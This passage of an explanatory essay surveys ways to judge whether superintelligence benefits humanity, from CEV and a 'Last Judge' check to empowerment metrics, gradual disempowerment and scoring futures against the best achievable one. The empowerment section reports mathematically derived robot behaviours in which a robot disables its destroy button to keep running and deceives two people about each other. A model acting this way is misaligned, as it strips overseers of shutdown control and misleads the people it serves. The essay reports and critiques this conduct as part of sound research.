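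The page concedes that the same reasoning would justify including only the people who build the AI, because they too could choose on reflection to include everyone else. The remaining reasons are fairness and peace. Living people can object to being left out, and "everyone alive" is a simple rule to unite behind. A commenter disputes this, because other people might want to count everyone who has ever lived, include future generations, or weight people by their present influence. The commenter adds that equal votes are an odd way to avoid a fight, because they take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation matters most.

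Yudkowsky also rejected extrapolating each person separately. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extended only the baby's existing desires might produce a kind of super-infant. Humanity could start with a collective decision and then choose to let individuals go their own way, but once individuals had done so, they could not reverse the choice for everyone.

The collective decision could be ugly. In 2004, Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that 80% of people are selfish even after extrapolation and would let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. The victims would have no vote because they don't yet exist. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the system. He asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a mistake. He would tell them not to build in their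 own values, so he thought he should follow the same advice.

He later proposed a safeguard in which the AI works out what the project's contributors would want on reflection and gives their extrapolated selves a single yes-or-no vote on humanity's CEV. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they held unchecked power. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down. This could prevent a terrible outcome, but it gives a small group a veto that the rest of humanity doesn't have.

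### Checking the answer

If a superintelligence reports what humanity would want, someone far less intelligent must decide whether to believe it. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. This limit would let the programmers stop the system but make it hard for them to steer it towards a future they preferred.

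A good future might appall people who saw it in advance. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the United States of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. Arbital makes the same point with ancient Greeks who look at the result of their coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and are horrified that it has no glorious deaths in battle. If they don't look, they won't be tempted to interfere, but they also won't catch a programming error that could turn their world into paperclips.

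The judge's approval is evidence that a future is good only if the judge is more likely to approve good futures than bad ones. Suppose the judge would approve 80% of good futures and 20% of bad ones. If good and bad futures were equally likely beforehand, approval raises the chance that the future is good from 50% to 80%. But if a flawed system is so persuasive that the judge would approve 80% of bad futures too, the chance stays at 50%.

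Repeated attempts make the check much weaker. If the same judge approves 80% of good futures and 20% of bad ones, but each attempt has only a 10% chance of being good, programmers who try once and give up after a refusal have an 18% chance of launching a bad future. The chance rises to 41% if they allow themselves three attempts and 67% if they allow twelve. Yudkowsky suggested a limit of three, and Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose flaws were hidden.

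People can often check work they couldn't have done themselves, as when a mathematician follows a proof she would never have found. Readers can check moral arguments in part, by spotting factual errors and contradictions, but these checks can't show how a person should weigh simplicity against intuition. In Yudkowsky's terms, when there is a short distance between what people want now and what they would want on reflection, they can hear the reasons and agree, so the AI's report is easy to test. At a medium distance, they can test it only by letting the AI educate them, which gives it a chance to manipulate them, and at a long distance they can only trust it.

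Bentham's Bulldog would establish that trust in advance. Professional philosophers would judge whether the AI was better at philosophy than the best humans, and the AI would have to make good decisions in low-stakes work, such as running a company, before anyone gave it larger responsibilities. Researchers would also look inside the system for hidden motives. Another proposal is to act only where AI systems from several developers agree. These tests would catch an incompetent system, and perhaps a dishonest one. They are less useful for judging an honest system whose conclusions the philosophers can't follow. Systems from different developers may also agree because they learned the same mistakes from much the same human writing.

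### Before such a system exists

Yudkowsky has never treated CEV as a finished plan. In 2004 he wrote that part of his essay on it was obsolete two days after he wrote it, and that he might drop the whole idea the following year. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, called CEV a candidate for the ideal solution but thought it might be very hard to implement, so researchers should also look for easier ones. According to Arbital, CEV is far too difficult for a first advanced AI, which should instead carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger. Under this plan, rival groups would agree in advance on CEV as the next step. In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky wrote that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV at all, even with a long time to think.

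What humanity would want on reflection is already clear in a few cases. We can conclude without a superintelligence that almost everyone would reject extinction, or a future in which a machine tortures them, however long they thought about it. Yudkowsky suggested that even a rough model of people today might predict some of what humanity would want. A government could also learn something about what citizens would want after a little more reflection by giving them the relevant facts and time to argue, then seeing which disagreements disappear. These methods wouldn't help much in ranking two futures that both contain free, healthy and happy people, and they couldn't determine how large a risk of extinction to accept for the better of the two.

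Even people who would never build such a system still find the idea hard to avoid. MacAskill writes about the "correct" moral view for convenience, but tells readers who don't believe in objective values to substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. On that reading, his estimates of how good the future could be depend on preferences nobody has yet observed. One practical response is to aim for what he calls viatopia, a society that keeps its options open while people go on thinking.

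The greater danger for now is that anyone can claim to know what humanity would want. Yudkowsky's rule for dealings between humans was that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final. Yudkowsky saw no reason to believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

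## The power people have to pursue their goals

We don't need to work out Fred's volition if we only aim to leave him able to act on it. The economist Amartya Sen proposed judging how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, instead of by their income or contentment. His best-known example compares a starving person with a fasting one, who also goes hungry but could eat. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and a say in politics, and argued that a just society brings everyone up to a threshold in each. Her list resembles an objective list account of welfare, except that its items are opportunities, which people are free to decline.

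If capabilities are what matter, superintelligence is good for humanity when people can do more with it than they could without it. A superintelligence can't improve its score on this measure by teaching people to want less, because the measure doesn't depend on what they want. It also can't improve its score by putting them in Nozick's experience machine, where they would be happy but could change almost nothing in the outside world.

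### Actions as signals

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which needs no list of capabilities. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) explains it by comparing an action to a signal someone sends into the world and an observation to a signal that comes back. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information a person's actions can carry to their later observations. Someone with four buttons that each light a different lamp has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four buttons light the same lamp, they have 0 bits.

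A little evidence suggests that people care about this quantity. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, researchers trained a language model to increase its users' empowerment, and the 18 people who tried it preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. The study was small, and users' preferences can mislead, as they did with the sycophantic chatbots.

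However, channel capacity does not depend on people's goals. It also assumes that people use their options perfectly, so a menu of 10,000 dishes counts as more empowering than a menu of 20, even for someone who would give up and order at random.

### Counting reachable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead. A goal is any condition of the world that a person might want, such as being on the far side of a locked door. For each goal *g*, *V*(*g*) is the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, given their knowledge, their mistakes and what everyone else, including the AI, is likely to do. Their power, in bits, is

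*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham use 2 in their experiment. The table applies the formula, with ζ at 2, to four simple situations.

| Situation | Chance of reaching each goal | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two certain outcomes | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 bits |
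| One certain outcome and no choice | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| A die roll that nobody controls | ⅙ for each of six | ⅙ | −2.6 bits |

If the exponent were 1, the choice between coin tosses would also be worth 1 bit, because the four probabilities of one half add up to 2. Channel capacity gives 1 bit too, since the person still decides which coin to toss. Squaring the probabilities makes unreliable options count for less, but how much less they should count is a matter of judgement. Someone who can choose which lottery to enter has some control, yet the formula gives them the same score as someone who has no choice at all.

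*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a follow-up paper, derives the formula from axioms. For example, adding an unreachable goal shouldn't change anyone's power, and a person's total power across two unconnected parts of life should be the sum of their power in each. The axioms require an exponent above 1 but don't fix it at 2. The argument for 2 is that it makes the scale symmetric. With *k* possible outcomes, power then ranges from −log₂ *k*, when everything is left to chance, to log₂ *k*, when the person controls everything.

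Because the formula accounts for people's mistakes, more options don't always give them more power. Suppose someone ordering from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the dish they want as any particular other dish. With two dishes, they have about 0.9 bits of power. Their power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 dishes and falls to 1.5 bits with 100, because they then get the dish they want only 17% of the time.

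### The last bit

An AI that served many people would have to combine their power into one total. Under the simplest version of the rule in the 2025 paper, a person with *W* bits of power adds −2^(−*W*) to the total. Someone with 0 bits adds −1, someone with 1 bit adds −½, and someone with 2 bits adds −¼. The amount a person adds gets closer to 0 as their power grows, but never reaches it.

This protects a person's last choice between two options. If Ann falls from 1 bit to 0, the total falls by ½. Bob already has at least 1 bit, so he contributes at least −½, and his contribution stays below 0 however much power he gains. His gain is therefore always less than ½ and can't make up for Ann's loss.

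Gains to two other people can outweigh Ann's loss, though. If Bob and Carol each go from 1 bit to a little more than 2, each adds a little more than ¼, and the total rises. Smaller gains can also outweigh her loss if enough people receive them. For example, if 1,025 people each have 1,024 reliable options, doubling everyone's options outweighs the loss of Ann's last choice. Heitzig and Potham show how to strengthen the protection by multiplying *W* by a number ξ (xi) before combining. Gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 people who start at Ann's level then can't outweigh the loss of her last bit. Protecting it against gains to eight billion people would take a ξ of 33, but an AI with that setting would give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that even their milder aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea that everyone has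 some minimal rights.

The rule usually favours sharing resources equally, but this depends on how resources turn into power. If each dollar buys the same number of bits, an even split is best. If power grows with the square of a person's resources, the AI may do better by giving everything to one person.

### Soft maximisation

An AI that fully maximised the total would always take the action with the best expected result. Heitzig and Potham propose that the AI instead choose at random, with better actions more likely. In their experiment, the AI is 32 times as likely to choose one action as another if the first action's expected score is half as far below zero. They expect the metric to miss some important aspects of power, and full maximisation could drive those aspects to terrible levels, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed for other incomplete goals. The AI's model of the world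 may also be wrong, and trying different actions can help correct it.

Random choice is also dangerous. In one thought experiment, a robot opens a series of boxes and hands a person the switches inside. Some switches destroy the world, and later boxes contain more of them. A robot that sometimes acts at random may flip one of these by accident. The more softly it maximises, the sooner it concludes that it should stop opening boxes, but the more likely it is to open another by mistake.

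The 2025 paper includes one learning experiment, in a small grid world where a simulated human stands behind a locked door. The robot had no information about where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that useful help can come from a goal that doesn't specify what the person wants. The grid had only one human, so the experiment couldn't test how the rule divides power between people.

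Heitzig and Potham worked out other behaviour mathematically, and some of it is less welcome:

- **Asking for confirmation.** If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot asks them to confirm it before acting. In the 2025 version it asks twice. In the 2026 version, which also counts the delay from the final round of questions, it asks once.
- **Keeping itself running.** Suppose a person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help and has a 1% chance in each period of pressing its pause button, and the same chance of pressing its destroy button. The robot will usually leave the pause button working and disable the other. If the chance of destruction is only 0.1%, it enables both, provided the person could still reach at least 92 goals without it.
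- **Deceiving people about each other.** In one game, a person who expects a selfish partner does best by cooperating. The robot gains by convincing both players that the other is selfish. Both then cooperate, and each has a 75% chance of success, whereas with accurate beliefs one would have a 100% chance and the other 33%.

Heitzig and Potham reply that such things happen only when they increase people's total power, so it isn't clear that they are bad. This doesn't help someone who doubts that the formula captures power. Many people would say that being able to switch off a machine matters more than one option in a hundred. To address the deception, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own.

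### Richer but less influential

People could also lose power without any AI seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. As AI takes over the work, institutions have less reason to keep people satisfied, and voting and consumer choice may lose their influence. A state funded by oil can ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on their taxes, and a state funded by AI would be in the same position. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might grow richer as they lose power, in which case neither consumption nor life expectancy would show the loss.

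*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That objection is relevant to how likely people are to lose influence, but a good measure of power should detect the loss however fast AI progresses.

The formula of Heitzig and Potham can fail this test badly when it is applied to individuals one at a time. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election in a country so large that a single vote makes practically no difference. Whichever candidate a voter supports, that candidate's chance of winning is ½, so the sum of squares is ½ and the election contributes −1 bit to the voter's power. If an AI then abolishes the election and announces that the first candidate will always win, the sum becomes 1 and the contribution rises to 0 bits. Everyone's score goes up because the outcome is more predictable, even though everyone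 has lost the vote.

A footnote in the 2026 paper mentions that measuring the power of groups as well as individuals would avoid this. Before the change, voters acting together can put either candidate in office, so as a group they have 1 bit of power, and after it they have none. But a country contains far too many possible groups to check them all, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly points out that scoring human influence from 0 to 1 requires a value judgement about which forms of influence matter. Such a score also doesn't show how that influence is distributed.

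Dependence on AI is also hard to detect because the formula counts every goal a person can reach with the AI's help, even if they couldn't reach it alone. Suppose an AI raises someone from 32 reliable options to 1,024, but over the years they forget how to manage without it, so they would have only 2 if it failed. While it works, their power is 10 bits instead of 5. But if there is a 10% chance that it has failed, their average contribution to the total is the same as that of someone with a steady 4.3 bits, so they were better off with their original 5. Heitzig and Potham suggest accounting for this by making the AI assume that it might break down, or even turn against people. The result then depends on the probability of failure it has to assume.

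*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a related loss that affects bystanders. When an assistant helps one person, everything a bystander wants may remain possible, but only through someone else's actions. Measures of which outcomes are possible then stay the same, but channel capacity falls because the bystander's own actions make less difference. Channel capacity, the older measure, captures this loss better than a measure of only whether people get what they want.

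### What could be tracked

Nobody can calculate these formulas for a whole society, so monitoring gradual disempowerment requires figures that statisticians can collect. One candidate is labour's share of national income, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable. But according to *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), the American share has fallen about 19% from its 1960 peak. That paper attributes the earlier part of the fall to globalisation and automation and the later part to the rise of a few dominant firms, so a further fall wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible.

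The labour share is also a poor measure of living standards. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that a technology that lowered labour's share would raise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it examined, if markets were competitive. This makes the share more useful here, because it can show that an economy depends less on its workers even while their pay is rising.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose economic and cultural indicators, such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of what people read and watch that AI produces. These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much control people have lost. A newspaper could use AI to write every article and still have a human editor decide what to print. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, similarly treats deferring to an AI as harmless in itself,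 but disempowering if it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own.

More direct tests would observe what happens when people try to use their influence. Researchers could check whether laws still change when public opinion does, how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation, and whether a tax office or hospital can still do its work with its AI switched off for a week. The last test matters most for detecting permanent losses of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it, which can happen while they keep their formal authority.

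*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index that compares what a person could have achieved alone with what they achieve when an AI advises them, judged by the goals they started with. The index does not cover changes that the advice makes to those goals. An index that did would have to distinguish education from manipulation.

### Power for what?

The basic formula counts every goal equally, including goals that nobody should pursue, so being able to poison a reservoir counts as an extra option. Heitzig and Potham reply that the AI would also count the victims' loss of power, so it would provide the means to do harm only if it expected people not to use them. They calculate a case of self-harm, in which a robot can offer someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person has 100 other options, the robot offers the pill only when the chance of their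 taking it in any period is below about one in a million. This would protect people from a passing impulse, but it would also deny the pill to a dying patient in constant pain, because the patient would be likely to take it.

This measure of power also counts options that nobody wants. Suppose a woman can either live near her daughter or take the job she has always wanted, which gives her 1 bit of power. An AI that took away both options and offered her 1,024 shades of kitchen paint would raise her power to 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham count all goals because people's actual goals change and are hard to infer, but they also describe a compromise in which the AI gives more weight to the goals it estimates a person is likely to have. The more the AI relies on these estimates, the more it resembles an ordinary assistant, and the more it gains from influencing what people want.

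They also concede that the score depends on how finely someone divides the goals. Counting every possible state of the world as a separate goal removes that choice, but the AI's model must still represent two shades of paint as either one state or two.

The measure works poorly for young children. A newborn can pursue hardly any goals, so the formula treats every newborn as severely deprived, although nothing is wrong. The AI's total includes future power as well as present power, which solves part of the problem. For example, a locked medicine cabinet takes an option away from a two-year-old but protects all the options they will have as an adult. Counting future power still doesn't explain why a baby's comfort matters now.

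The total also falls whenever anyone is born, because each person adds a negative amount. Adding a third person with 10 bits to a world of two such people lowers its score, even if all three are glad to be alive. If the sum leaves out the dead, human extinction brings the total to 0, the highest score possible. Counting the dead as people with no options would prevent that, but a humanity that peacefully stopped having children would still score better than one that continued. Heitzig and Potham note that large applications would raise questions of population ethics and of who counts as human. Their formula covers only humans. If it also covered digital minds, every new copy would lower the total, and a copy with 0 bits would lower it as much as 1,024 people with 10 bits each.

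Finally, a powerful person can be miserable. A billionaire with severe depression may be able to achieve more goals than almost anyone and enjoy none of them. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay in favour of empowerment as a goal for AI, points out that power helps with nearly every other aim. That explains why people seek power, but it is worth little to someone who gets nothing from achieving those aims. Heitzig and Potham claim only that power is essential for well-being, which allows that other things matter too.

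The 2026 paper suggests a more modest use that fits this claim better. An AI could pursue another objective, such as helping its user, and rule out any action that it expects to reduce humanity's total power in the long run. This limit wouldn't itself relieve the billionaire's depression, but the AI could still try to help with it.

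## Value as a fraction of the best achievable future

An AI that never reduced anyone's power could still leave humanity with a much worse future than it might have had. For example, people might keep every freedom they have now but never settle other stars, where vastly more people could have lived good lives. Some philosophers count this as a loss because they judge a future by how much of humanity's potential it achieves. By this standard, superintelligence benefits humanity if it raises the share of that potential we can expect to achieve, even if no one alive today gains.

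### The chance of avoiding catastrophe

The older, pass-or-fail version of this measure is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value, such as a world dictatorship that never ends.

The main argument for this measure is the size of the possible future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling it. Simulated people would need fewer resources. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second and a human brain about 10¹⁷, so about 10³⁸ potential lives would be lost in a century's delay.

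Bostrom concludes that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, although these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. At that rate, a five-year pause in launching superintelligence is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by half a millionth of a percentage point. In his later person-affecting model, the same pause had to cut a 20% risk to just under 10% to be worthwhile.

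Bostrom's calculation assumes that future lives will be worth living, that each one adds value however many others there are, and that it doesn't matter when people live. He thinks the conclusion survives if these assumptions are only partly true. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead stresses that much depends on whether it matters that future people exist at all, and on whether each further period of flourishing adds less value than the one before.

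In 2013, Bostrom recommended that people acting for the impartial good maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule of thumb maxipok. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a case where the rule goes wrong. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. Under maxipok, people should form the government because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%, even though it lowers the expected value of the future from 99% of its potential to 95%.

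Such cases wouldn't arise if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal. Bostrom has suggested that many good civilisations might eventually become about equally good. Forethought points out that even if some civilisations did, different groups may divide space between them. If one group makes nearly ideal use of its galaxies and the others waste theirs, the future could achieve any fraction of its potential, depending on the first group's share of the galaxies.

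### Scoring a future with a gamble

*No Easy Eutopia* scores futures on a scale instead of as pass or fail. Extinction scores 0, provided that no valuable successor replaces humanity, and the best feasible future scores 1. A future scores *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. For example, peace and plenty on Earth would score 0.3 if it were as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. This method is the standard gamble from health economics, applied to a whole civilisation. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it scores above 0.5, and a eutopia if it scores above 0.9.

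Scores can also be negative. A future worth −1 is so bad that a coin flip between it and the best future would be no better than extinction.

The numbers make sense only if the ranking of gambles satisfies four axioms, which come from the theory of expected utility.

| Axiom | What it requires | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good | People who think some futures can't be compared, such as a devout civilisation and a scientific one |
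| Transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C | The few philosophers who would give it up to avoid the repugnant conclusion |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | People who think no prize could justify any risk of eternal torture |
| Independence | If A is better than B, it remains better when the same chance of C is added to both, and likewise if they are equally good | People who think a fair lottery for a scarce medicine is better than simply giving it to either patient |

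Under some ethical theories, no outcome can be better than another from an impartial point of view, so there is no ranking. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared, is a very substantial one, though they cite Erik Carlson's work showing that some incomplete rankings still allow this kind of measurement. People who reject consequentialism can still use the scale, since it only ranks outcomes.

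### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill estimates the expected value of the future by multiplying two numbers. Surviving, *S*, is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing, *F*, is the expected value of the future if we avoid one. *F* is unrelated to the survey scores of the same name.

If *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future perfect, without changing the risk of catastrophe, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the essay series gives three other pairs of estimates, and the table shows the gains for all four.

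| Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Gain from ensuring survival | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

Forethought guesses that the ratio is around 100. Nobody has measured either factor, and the ratio is very sensitive to both. For example, if *F* stays at 10%, raising the estimate of *S* from 80% to 99% raises the ratio from 36 to 891.

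The two factors may also be linked. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, because most catastrophes occur in badly run worlds. The future they saved is then worth only 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the overall average of 10%. Forethought adds that extinction may lose less value than it seems to, because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or aliens might settle our part of the universe.

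It is also hard to decide where to draw the line between catastrophe and survival. In the supplement, a catastrophe is anything that leaves the future within 0.1 percentage points of extinction. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post summarising the 2026 paper, argued that most of the lasting mistakes Forethought worries about would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, so they would already count as existential catastrophes.

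Moving the line between catastrophe and survival can change the ratio a great deal, even if the forecast stays the same. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 40% chance of a future worth 2%, and a 40% chance of one worth 18%. With the line at 0.1%, *S* is 80%, *F* is 10% and the ratio is 36. If a future worth 2% counts as a catastrophe, *S* is 40% and *F* is 18%. Replacing every catastrophe with an average surviving future gains 10 points, while perfecting the surviving futures gains 33, so the ratio is about 3.

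### Many ways to go wrong

The lower *F* is, the stronger the case for working on flourishing. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it is low, starting with the present, which looks deeply flawed from many moral perspectives. People who oppose abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, while cosmopolitans, who give everyone equal concern regardless of nationality, see millions of children dying of preventable diseases. A future civilisation would face more choices of this kind, often with no safe option. Some environmentalists would think that filling other star systems with people destroyed nearly everything worth protecting, while people who value flourishing lives would think that leaving those systems as nature reserves wasted almost all of the civilisation's potential.

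If a single serious mistake can ruin an otherwise good future, value behaves like a product of several factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill's model has *N* independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages ½, so the product averages (½)^*N*, which is about 0.03 for five factors. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, the scores average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

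Mostly great futures are rare in this model. With five factors, the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile, has a product of about 0.64, and only about one future in 160 is at least half as good.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. They are probably correlated, since a wise and careful civilisation would tend to do well on most of them and a cruel one badly. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same value, the average product is 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about one future in eight is mostly great. The number of factors also depends partly on how they are described. Splitting "freedom" into political and personal freedom, and treating the two as independent, halves the estimated average value of the future without adding any information about it. The model is more useful for showing how one flaw could spoil a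 future than for estimating how likely that is.

### Linear and bounded value

Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument is about scale. They describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all very happy and free to live almost as they like. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. This future's score depends on how value increases with resources, even though most people would consider it close to ideal.

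On the total view, value is linear in resources, at least on very large scales, so two galaxies of equally happy people are worth twice as much as one. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the value of the best achievable future, and a utopia confined to our solar system would have far less. A mostly great future would therefore have to use most of the resources within reach. If the best uses are much better than the others, it would also have to use those resources for almost exactly the right thing.

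The evidence that the best uses of resources are far more valuable than the rest is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the sensations of light, sound and weight rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. In informal polls that Forethought mentions, people generally refused a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. The 2026 paper takes no position on whether the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times better than the rest. It also warns against inferring that good outcomes are unlikely just because most possible arrangements of matter are worthless. General Motors,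 for example, reliably produces working cars even though almost no arrangement of matter is one.

Linear views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. Many people find this absurd and conclude that value must have an upper bound. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most bounded views make great futures rare too, and they consider three versions:

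- **A bound on the value of the whole universe.** The universe probably contains many alien civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. A short stretch of a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so doubling humanity's contribution still almost doubles the gain, as on a linear view.
- **Separate bounds on the good and the bad that humanity adds.** Suppose that one star system of happy people takes the good more than halfway to its bound, and one star system of misery takes the bad more than halfway to an equal bound. If humanity settles all 10²² stars it can reach and a single one goes wrong, the future scores less than 0.5. The same fraction of the world's wealth today, about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent.
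- **A bound on humanity's net contribution.** If the bad is subtracted from the good before the bound applies, a large civilisation can contain a good deal of misery and still be mostly great. This is the only version that makes great futures fairly common.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that with a net bound, a tiny change can make a huge difference to a future's value. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out a much larger number of happy ones, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. A view with a net bound can also rank one option above another that is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value.

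These are real problems, but the example of the cancelling galaxies is remote from any decision people face. The linear view can justify risking extinction for a grander future, which bears directly on whether to build superintelligence. Someone who finds that implication harder to accept than the tipping problem can reasonably keep the net bound and conclude that great futures are not so rare.

### Futures worse than extinction

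The two-factor model assumes that *F*, the expected value of the future if we survive, is positive. If *F* were negative, raising the chance of survival would make things worse. Forethought simply assumes this is not the case. In *Discussion Thread*, a 2025 online debate about whether to prioritise survival or a better future, one participant agreed that the value of surviving seems positive, "but not robustly so".

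Bounded views make this problem harder. A wonderful world ten times the size would plausibly be much less than ten times as good, but a hell ten times the size seems about ten times as bad. If value is bounded above but not below, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of the best one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the effect with a cautious option and an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of a eutopia and 5% of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of a dystopia. In the table below, the eutopia counts as the best feasible future and the dystopia as the worst. The values for common-sense utopia and the worst future are the essay's illustrative ones.

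| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounds | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Bounds on good and bad | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Bound on good only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

The ambitious option is by far the best if neither good nor bad is bounded, but far worse than extinction if only good is bounded. Even two people who measure everything against the same best future must also agree on how much weight to give suffering before they can compare the options.

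### What counts as the best

The top of the scale is also uncertain. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future using the forecast of someone much better informed than we are, who still can't predict chance events. If they used each person's own forecast, every improvement in humanity's prospects would raise the standard too. Nobody has the better-informed forecast, so any score depends on a guess about what it would contain.

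The standard also changes with discoveries that have nothing to do with how well anyone lives. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this cut the score of any future on Earth to less than a billionth of what it had been, although life in that future would be just as good.

There may be no best future. If humanity could create infinite value, every finite future would be worth less than even the smallest chance of doing so, and the scale would give all of them 0. Forethought finds a similar problem for people who are unsure how good the best use of resources is. Someone might think it is a thousand times better than typical uses, but be unable to rule out a hundred thousand times or ten billion times. If these figures grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the expected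 value of the best use is infinite. Some ways of comparing value between moral theories lead to this result, and Forethought takes that as a sign that these methods give too much weight to extreme possibilities.

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a LessWrong summary of the essay, raised the problem that people disagree about what "best" means. Each moral theory has its own best future, so 0.3 on one theory's scale may not represent the same amount of value as 0.3 on another's.

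### A wonderful world with a tiny score

If humanity never left the solar system, a superintelligence that gave everyone on Earth a wonderful life would, on a linear view, score almost the same as one that left them all in poverty. Both futures would score so close to 0 that even the first, a common-sense utopia, would count as an existential catastrophe under the 0.1-point rule, though hardly anyone living in it would describe it that way.

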